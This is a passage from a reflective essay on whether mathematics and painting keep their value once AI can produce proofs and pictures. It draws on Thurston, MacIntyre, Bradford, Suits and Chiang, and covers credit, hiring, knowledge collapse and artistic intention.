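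The example leaves out two things that matter to critics of refusal. First, AI companies may solve Ana's problem even if she and Ben both keep their word, in which case they would have lost time and protected nothing. tasmin sees this difficulty and would leave the choice to each field. If 60% of the specialists in a famous conjecture wanted to attack it with AI, she would accept that even if she had voted against it, but a vote against using AI wouldn't bind OpenAI. Second, other people would benefit from the theorem. An agreement not to compete can help the people who make it but hurt those who wanted the proof or book cover sooner.

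### Leaving, joining or changing the job

Some people leave their field to escape the competition. The costume designer in Jiang's survey was trying to leave and planned to do a PhD outside art, while an art director in the same survey had no choice and said, "They fired me". One illustrator found it demoralising to see younger artists give up because they saw no future in art. A survey of working artists excludes those who have already left. Far more young mathematicians have thought about leaving than have decided to.

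Others, such as Jacob Tsimerman and Ken Ono, have moved from universities to AI companies. The two had very different reasons, and the Association for Human Mathematics would not admit either of them. tasmin thinks AI safety is critically important but suspects that companies will lure discouraged mathematicians into safety teams to fix problems the companies are creating. The Leiden group is more forgiving, noting that industry has offered good pay and interesting work while universities were short of money and many academic jobs were insecure.

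Senior mathematicians can also try to change the job. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to abandon "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on proving results first and on a list of papers. They would judge candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and joint work, since a paper no longer shows what its author can do. Mathematicians would explore and explain what AI finds, and repair and formalise the existing literature. Students would learn to work both with and without AI. In the example, such hiring would shrink Ben's advantage from letting a model write his papers.

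In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes giving credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation" of a result, much as universities have rewarded proofs of open problems. There is no computer check for whether an explanation is compelling, so committees would have to rely on taste. They would also need to know whether the candidate or a model wrote it.

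Some of these ideas have begun to reach the people who hire. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) urges departments to start changing how they review and hire people now, to put students and early-career researchers first, and to give credit for large joint projects. It concedes that this will create more work for professors, at least for a time. Spending an afternoon in discussion with each of 20 candidates takes far longer than counting their papers. These discussions may also favour people who are confident, speak fluent English or already know someone on the committee, differences that a list of papers partly hides.

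Each client decides separately what to buy, so illustrators have no equivalent of a hiring committee to reform. An illustrator who wants to change the terms of her work mostly has to find different clients. One of Jiang's respondents found that publishers strictly enforced a ban on AI while advertisers used it more and more.

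## Is a practice worth less once a machine does it better?

Clients and hiring committees decide what artists and mathematicians get paid for. Whether painting or proving theorems is still worth a person's time is a different question, and a pessimist could argue that it isn't:

1. A practice is valuable only for what it produces.
2. A machine now produces the same things better.
3. So people who carry on with the practice add nothing of value.

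Some practices are worth less once a machine does them better. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and armies employed people, known as computers, to do sums all day. The employers needed the numbers and didn't care who worked them out. Machines have been better at sums for decades, as Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, and hardly anyone wants those jobs back.

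To see whether proofs and paintings differ, suppose that Nadia, a mathematician, spends two years proving a conjecture. The next day, a model that has never seen her proof produces the same one, word for word, in an hour. Ruth, a painter, spends a month on a picture of the harbour where her father kept his boat, and a machine then makes a painting that nobody can tell from hers. These coincidences are absurd, but they remove any difference between the products. If the pessimist's first premise is true, the model's proof is worth exactly as much as Nadia's, and the machine's painting exactly as much as Ruth's. Anyone who values the human versions more has to explain what matters besides the product. If the machine's versions were slightly better, whatever else matters would also have to outweigh their higher quality.

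### Was the theorem ever the point?

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians don't really produce theorems. "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote. He observed that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't want them. He made a similar point about the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with an enormous computer calculation, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the result, but that they wanted a proof a person could understand.

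Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistakes. His first subject was foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers like those of an onion. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces can have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it.

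Many interesting questions remained, so he looked for other explanations. His papers had left out most of the background and intuition behind his results, which made the subject very hard for newcomers to learn. He had been right to assume that other people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for their own theorems.

*W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) adds that Thurston called for more work on foliations in the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field. He recommended his predecessors' more geometric methods because his own made the foliations hard to picture. Mathematicians have since returned to some of his questions. Gaël Meigniez, for example, has shown that many spaces of four or more dimensions have foliations in which every layer passes arbitrarily close to every point.

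Thurston behaved differently when he moved on to three-dimensional spaces. He sent notes to a mailing list of about 1,200 people, concentrated on teaching his ways of thinking, and was slow to publish theorems he could already prove. This gave other people a chance to earn credit, and the subject thrived. An AI company could do the same, though one racing its competitors has little reason to delay publishing.

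David Bessis builds on Thurston to explain why AI threatens mathematicians even if proving theorems was never the goal of mathematics. In what he calls the theorem economy, mathematicians create value by inventing concepts but get jobs by proving theorems. This worked for a long time because people could rarely solve a famous problem without inventing a new concept, so a hard theorem was good evidence that its author had had a good idea. One of Bessis's own theorems was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions. Finding those definitions was the hard part, but they would have earned him little by themselves.

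AI can now prove a theorem without producing a concept that anyone else can use. In April 2026, Bessis imagined that a year later a company would announce a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one could understand. He didn't expect exactly that to happen, but the real proof arrived seven months later and was more than eight times as long.

Schools have a similar problem with essays. Teachers set essays on *Macbeth* because pupils used to have to think about the play to write one, not because anyone needs more essays on it. If a chatbot writes the essay, the teacher still gets an essay but no longer has evidence that the pupil thought about the play.

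In *Disgusted by AI?*, Marcus Zibrowius (2026), a professor in Düsseldorf, calls the idea that mathematicians always cared most about shared understanding a "feel-good fairy-tale". He asks his colleagues when they last applied for a grant to find a clearer proof of a known theorem, and whether they worry more about a rival finishing first or a reader being confused. One eminent mathematician told him about working through the summer holidays to publish a construction from an AI model, because anyone else who asked the model would get the same answer. At a panel in 2012, a young mathematician asked how the profession could become more like music, in which performers count as much as composers. Zibrowius concludes that AI companies have only taken the existing culture of mathematics to its extreme.

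Zibrowius seems right about what mathematicians reward, and Bessis describes the rewards similarly. But the pessimist's premise is about what makes mathematics valuable, and a profession can reward the wrong thing for a long time, especially when the right thing is hard to measure. Zibrowius himself suggests that the priorities may have been wrong. His argument is stronger against mathematicians who blame the AI companies for a race they were already running.

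Critics on social media say that mathematicians discovered the importance of understanding only after they began to lose at proving theorems. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard concedes that a few years ago many of his colleagues would have happily agreed that the biggest prizes go to the people who prove the hardest theorems. He still rejects the charge, because those theorems also brought new understanding. Thurston's essay supports him, because it appeared three decades before this dispute. In Quanta Magazine's recorded panel discussion *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Ravi Vakil similarly said that mathematicians had always valued understanding and had used various proxies for it. Nobody had to say whether hard theorems or new understanding mattered more as long as the two came together.

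But Thurston can't speak for everybody. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked his essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should be careful about assuming others have the same needs. More recently, *As Thurston Says?* criticised drawing general conclusions from isolated quotations by famous mathematicians, whose opinions about their own practice differ and change. The MIT survey, whose respondents ranked understanding and beauty above solving problems, is somewhat better evidence. But they answered after AI had started solving problems, which may have influenced their ranking.

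Even if Thurston is right, his argument only partly answers the pessimist. It replaces theorems with human understanding as the product of mathematics, but a machine might produce that understanding too. Nadia's proof and the model's are identical, so a reader will learn the same things from either. People have already learned from AI proofs. On the panel, Alex Kontorovich said that about a week after the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, human mathematicians used its ideas to settle another well-known question, the sum-product problem.

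The remaining difference is that after two years of work, Nadia understands the proof, knows which other approaches fail and can answer questions about it. When the model produces a proof in an hour, nobody has that knowledge until someone reads what it wrote. This gives people a reason to keep studying mathematics, but much less reason to insist on finding the proofs themselves.

The argument helps Ruth less. She may have learned a lot about light on water, but few people would say that paintings exist to help us understand harbours, and someone who commissions a picture for a calendar just wants the picture.

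### A library containing every proof

In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, imagines a library where superintelligent AI has placed every possible proof. Mathematicians could read any of them but could never write a new one. Litt believes they would be "unbelievably excited" and would get to work at once. "My job wouldn't even change at all," he said. "The job now is to try to understand things."

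Litt is surely right that the readers would have plenty to do. Almost everything in the library would be true but dull, so they would need to decide what was worth reading. They would then have to work through it, compare it with other proofs and explain it to each other. Graduate students are already in this position on a smaller scale, since the answers to most of the questions they study are in print.

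Kirwin Hampshire's version is less pleasant because AI has also done the choosing and explaining. He asks readers to suppose that any theorem they set out to prove "had already been proved in 100 wonderful ways", with companies paying mathematicians to train the models to be interesting and beautiful. Hampshire grants that people could still learn mathematics and talk about it, but objects that they would never discover anything new. Most of the books in Litt's library would also lack the human discoverer whose path Litt likes to follow.

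Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoc at the Indian Institute of Technology Dharwad, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026) that he enjoys finding an idea for himself even when other people already know it, but feels "an additional happiness" when it seems to be new. The library would take that additional happiness away from every mathematician at once, though they could still enjoy finding ideas for themselves.

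Sadhukhan calls himself a recreational mathematician in spirit, so he may be easier to console than most. More than half of the young mathematicians in the MIT survey would rather leave than only digest proofs. If people understand a proof largely by searching for it, as some respondents thought, readers who had never searched would understand less than Litt imagines, and his job would change a good deal. Litt has a permanent post and was answering a question about what he would enjoy, while the students were answering one about a career.

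Nadia could ignore the library and look for the proof herself. She would probably learn as much as if the book didn't exist, but she couldn't be the first to prove the theorem, and whatever she found would be of little use to anyone else.

Ruth would mind a library of pictures less. A theorem needs proving only once, but Claude Monet painted the same haystacks about 25 times, and nobody thinks the first canvas made the others pointless. Ruth would likewise still have reason to paint the harbour after a machine had painted it. But what Litt offers Nadia would be a poor substitute for Ruth's work, because studying proofs is a large part of being a mathematician, whereas someone who only studies pictures is a critic or a gallery visitor.

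### Can understanding survive without specialists?

Litt's readers share one library, but they would also need each other. In an essay for Proofs and Prompts, Sadhukhan also fears that superb results will pile up while fewer people can follow them or have any reason to try. (He discloses that ChatGPT helped him draft the essay.) This is one form of what some writers call knowledge collapse. Andrew Peterson used the term in 2024 for a related danger, that people who rely on readily available AI answers will gradually lose less common knowledge that those answers tend to omit.

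Books and computer files don't necessarily prevent this. As a graduate student, Thurston found that specialists knew many things that might not be written down anywhere. They could explain an idea when he asked, or send him to somebody else who could. He estimated that one specialist could often explain a new proof to another in minutes, with gestures and sketches, while a talk on it would take an hour and the paper would take hours or days to read. When a subject loses its specialists, only the papers are left, and newcomers tend to take them too literally.

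In 1994 he thought that few people still understood foliations as well as the experts had in his youth, even though the main theorems were in print. In a later answer, reproduced in an AMS blog post, he wrote that revolutions in mathematics "are not self-sustaining" and depend heavily on the community.

Suppose 40 people understand a subject, and the number halves every ten years because students are choosing other careers. After 30 years five people are left, and after 50 years about one. A subject can disappear this way even if no one bans it or refutes anything in it. Quanta Magazine quotes a mathematician who warns of the same timescale: "If we don't adapt, there's just no more math in 50 years."

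Credit makes the problem worse because people have little reason to tidy up a result that somebody else has claimed. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of his last invited talk, after he had left academia, and he never wrote down the proof. He had hoped that a young mathematician would do it, but realised that he had removed the incentive by claiming the result. He expects formal mathematics to split into a part that people understand and a part he calls "Mathslop", where the results are certainly correct but no human has ever understood the proofs.

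AI could also help keep subjects alive. A student in 2060 who wants to revive a forgotten field may be able to question a model, which Thurston's readers couldn't do with his papers. Matt Baker already uses AI mainly to understand mathematics, and Go professionals improved by studying with a program that no one can beat. But even a good tutor can't give a student a reason to want to learn. Thurston noticed that most mathematicians find it hard to stay excited about a subject, even when they are making progress, unless they have colleagues who share their excitement.

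Paintings depend less on specialists than proofs do. People could enjoy a picture of the harbour for centuries after the last painter died, although nobody would know how to paint another. A proof that no one can follow is useful only for showing that its result is true. The need to keep a community of specialists going is therefore a better argument for employing Nadia than for employing Ruth, and it would justify training mathematicians even if machines proved every new result first.

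### The value of doing something difficult

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives a different reason to reject the pessimist's first premise. In *After Virtue* (1981), he imagines an adult who teaches chess to an unwilling child by offering sweets for playing and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, it has every reason to cheat. But in time the child may come to care about things that chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, which it can't get by cheating.

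MacIntyre calls the sweets external goods. Money and prestige are external goods too, because people can get them in other ways, and what one person gains is usually unavailable to the rest. People can get internal goods only by taking part in the practice. Nadia's promotion is an external good. Her understanding of a proof she found is an internal good, and so is the judgement she developed during 18 months of wrong turns.

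A mathematician can lose a promotion if a model's result is published first, but they keep the understanding they gained from the work. The model can't give that understanding to someone who hasn't done the work. Vakil said on the panel that the first time a student answers a question is exciting because the student has learned how to think. This is true even if a thousand other people, or a machine, answered it earlier.

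MacIntyre's account, though, leaves some of a practice's value within a machine's reach. He counts both the excellence of the pictures and the life of a painter among the internal goods of portrait painting. A machine could produce an excellent picture, but Ruth would still have the month of looking and deciding, and the life made up of such months.

In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford argues that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product, and that the person must bring about the product competently, with some grasp of how the process leads to it. In her view, part of an achievement's value comes from exercising the will and the ability to reason, which may explain why the effort matters. The product need not be worth much, so climbing a mountain can be a great achievement even though the climber brings nothing back.

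On this account, the two proofs differ even though every word is the same. Nadia's took her two difficult years, and she knows why each step is there. The model produced its proof in an hour, and nothing suggests that the work was hard for it. Someone who types the conjecture into a chatbot and receives the proof has achieved very little, however good the proof is. Someone who spends months steering a model through a problem may have achieved a good deal, depending on how much of the difficulty they had to overcome themselves.

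One might object that if difficulty creates value, Nadia should have written the whole proof with her wrong hand. Bradford can answer that this would have taken more effort but no more reasoning. Still, the objection shows that people don't always admire difficulty for its own sake. They expect it to come from the task, and the difficult way can look like a stunt when an easy one is available.

Bernard Suits saw nothing wrong with doing something the hard way when an easier way exists. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she uses a club because she wants to do it the difficult way. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything people need, including all scientific knowledge. People who miss building houses or doing science can still do them as games,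 by choosing not to use the machines or look up the answers.

This helps to explain what changes for Nadia when AI can prove her conjecture. Her two years of work were a necessary obstacle while nobody had the proof. Once AI can produce it, the obstacle is unnecessary, and if she still chooses to do the work, she is playing a game in Suits's sense, though her thinking may be the same. Timothy Gowers unknowingly played such a game when he worked on Euler's theorem as a boy, and he might have enjoyed it less if he had known.

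Suits anticipated this problem near the end of the book, where the Grasshopper has a vision of people in utopia deciding that a life of games is hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than those built by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they treat the computers as enemies of humanity and ban them. Comparing these people to the Association for Human Mathematics would be unkind and only partly fair, because some of its members joined for other reasons and mathematicians still have open questions that no machine has answered.

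### A salary or a pastime?

In 2005 a helicopter landed on the summit of Mount Everest. People still climb the mountain on foot, which suggests that an easier way to the top doesn't destroy the value of climbing. But most climbers pay tens of thousands of dollars to do it. Many of the people who earn a living there are guides, whom clients pay for a service they want.

Internal goods and achievement therefore give Nadia and Ruth good reasons to carry on, but they don't give anyone else much reason to pay them. An essay in Boston Review quotes the mathematician Pierre Deligne, who chose his career on learning that "one could earn one's living by playing". It describes mathematics as one of the few remaining examples of unalienated labour, work that people do because they like it. But universities paid Deligne because mathematicians taught students and their play sometimes proved very useful,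 not because he enjoyed it. The essay's example is the study of infinite sums, which led to set theory and eventually to the theory of computation.

If AI can supply the useful theorems, the case for paying mathematicians has to rest on the other things they do for people. They can teach, decide which questions matter, and maintain enough understanding to notice when a model's answers are correct but beside the point. Bessis also expects a sharper division between pure and applied mathematics. He thinks that spending ten billion dollars on computing to solve the equations of plasma would make sense if it brought fusion power sooner, even if people took another century to understand the solution. He wouldn't say the same of the Riemann hypothesis. The pessimist's first premise is nearly true of fusion, because people mainly want the reactor. But in most pure mathematics, a proof is of little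 use if it doesn't help anyone understand the subject.

Etingof and Gerovitch say that mathematicians should preserve and expand humanity's capacity to develop, understand and communicate mathematics, rather than compete with machines to produce theorems. That capacity is a public benefit, so it could justify public salaries, but someone would have to decide how many. A country might need 5,000 people who understand advanced mathematics, or 500. Nobody had to work out the number while the same people were also proving the theorems.

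People can still get paid for excelling at some things that machines do better, such as chess, but only if there are spectators. Few people would pay to watch Nadia think. Ruth might do better if she painted in front of an audience, though for most of her working life she would still depend on income from her pictures.

The pessimist could accept all this and say that mathematics and painting will become hobbies, like sailing after steamships. That is less bleak than calling them worthless, but it would still be a large change, because very few people can spend two years of evenings on one conjecture. Some achievements and internal goods may be available only to people who can do the work all day, for years, among others who do the same. MacIntyre thought that practices can't survive for long without institutions, and institutions depend on money and status. If the salaries disappear, the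 remaining hobby may be much shallower.

### What the painter chose

For art, one can also challenge the pessimist's second premise by denying that the machine has produced the same thing. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang does so in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (New Yorker, August 2024). He describes art as the result of a great many choices. A writer makes roughly 10,000 choices in a 10,000-word story, one per word, while someone who gives a model a 100-word prompt makes about 100. The model has to fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating a particular writer, which is derivative.

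Chiang also argues that when a friend says she is happy to see you, the words matter because she means them. A language model can produce the same sentence without being happy or wanting to tell you anything. In 2024 Google withdrew an Olympic advert in which a father asks the company's model to help his daughter write a fan letter to an athlete. Many viewers felt the child's own clumsy letter would have been better, presumably because the athlete didn't need polished prose.

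The two harbour pictures show why the arguments are separate. Ruth left out the new hotel on the quay because it wasn't there when her father was alive. The machine's picture has no hotel either, but nobody chose to leave it out. A viewer who asks why the hotel is missing can learn Ruth's reason, but for the machine's picture there is only a statistical explanation. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, describe the general problem as a decoupling of a work's outward form from the thought that used to go into making it. A model can now create a pleasing landscape that no real place directly inspired.

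They apply the same idea to proofs, but each step in a proof is either valid or not, whatever the author had in mind, so Nadia's intentions can't make her proof any more correct than the model's. Intentions matter more to how a mathematician presents the work. On the panel, Akshay Venkatesh compared his work to exploring a landscape and thinking about how to make it interesting for his colleagues. Nadia can explain why she put the surprising lemma first. If the two texts are identical, though, a reader who only wants to learn the mathematics loses nothing by reading the model's.

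Chiang's case is weakest where he counts choices. Marcel Duchamp made very few when he submitted a urinal to an exhibition in 1917 under the title *Fountain*, and artists have been arguing about them ever since. A photographer can take a great picture by pressing a button once. Chiang replies that photographers make many choices, which people took time to recognise. But if critics were slow to see the choices in photography, they may also be slow to see them in work made with AI.

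Some artists do make many choices when they use AI. Chiang himself mentions the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL·E 2 to arrive at the 20 he exhibited. Chiang accepts that a person could make art this way, but he doubts that companies will build tools for it, since they sell AI by promising a lot of output for little effort. He notes that Miller couldn't get comparable results from later versions of DALL·E. His prediction about companies doesn't settle what happens when artists build their own tools. Holly Herndon, for example, trained a model on her own voice and decided who could use it and how, although other people then chose what to sing.

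A large number of prompts doesn't guarantee much control, either. Jason Allen, who won the Colorado prize in 2022, told the US Copyright Office that he had entered at least 624 prompts to make his picture. In 2023 the office refused to register it unless he gave up any claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated. It regarded his prompts as suggestions that the software had interpreted, rather than as decisions about what would be in the picture. Someone who picks the best of 624 shells on a beach has shown taste, but she didn't make the shell. Miller's case is stronger because he kept revising the images. The number of prompts seems to matter less than how far the artist's decisions explain what is in the finished work.

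Chiang's claim about bland or derivative prose has also only partly held up. Expert readers preferred human prose to what AI wrote from ordinary prompts, but not to what it wrote after training on one author's complete works. Those later passages may still have been derivative, since imitation was the task. Better models can therefore undermine the argument that AI art must be bad, but they won't refute the argument from intention, which doesn't depend on quality.

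There is an older argument against this view, however. In 1946 the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley wrote that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. If they are right about painting too, the two harbour pictures are equally good, and the story about Ruth's father matters to her biography but not to their quality. People can find a real sunset beautiful without supposing that anybody chose the colours. Chiang can reply that beauty is only one of the things we want from art. Many people also want to know how the world looks to somebody else, which they can't learn from a sunset.

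Which of the two harbour paintings people want depends on what the picture is for. A dentist who needs something calm for the waiting room can hang either one, and the patients will lose nothing. Ruth's mother will want the one her daughter painted. If somebody swapped the canvases, she would no longer have what she wanted, even though she would never know.
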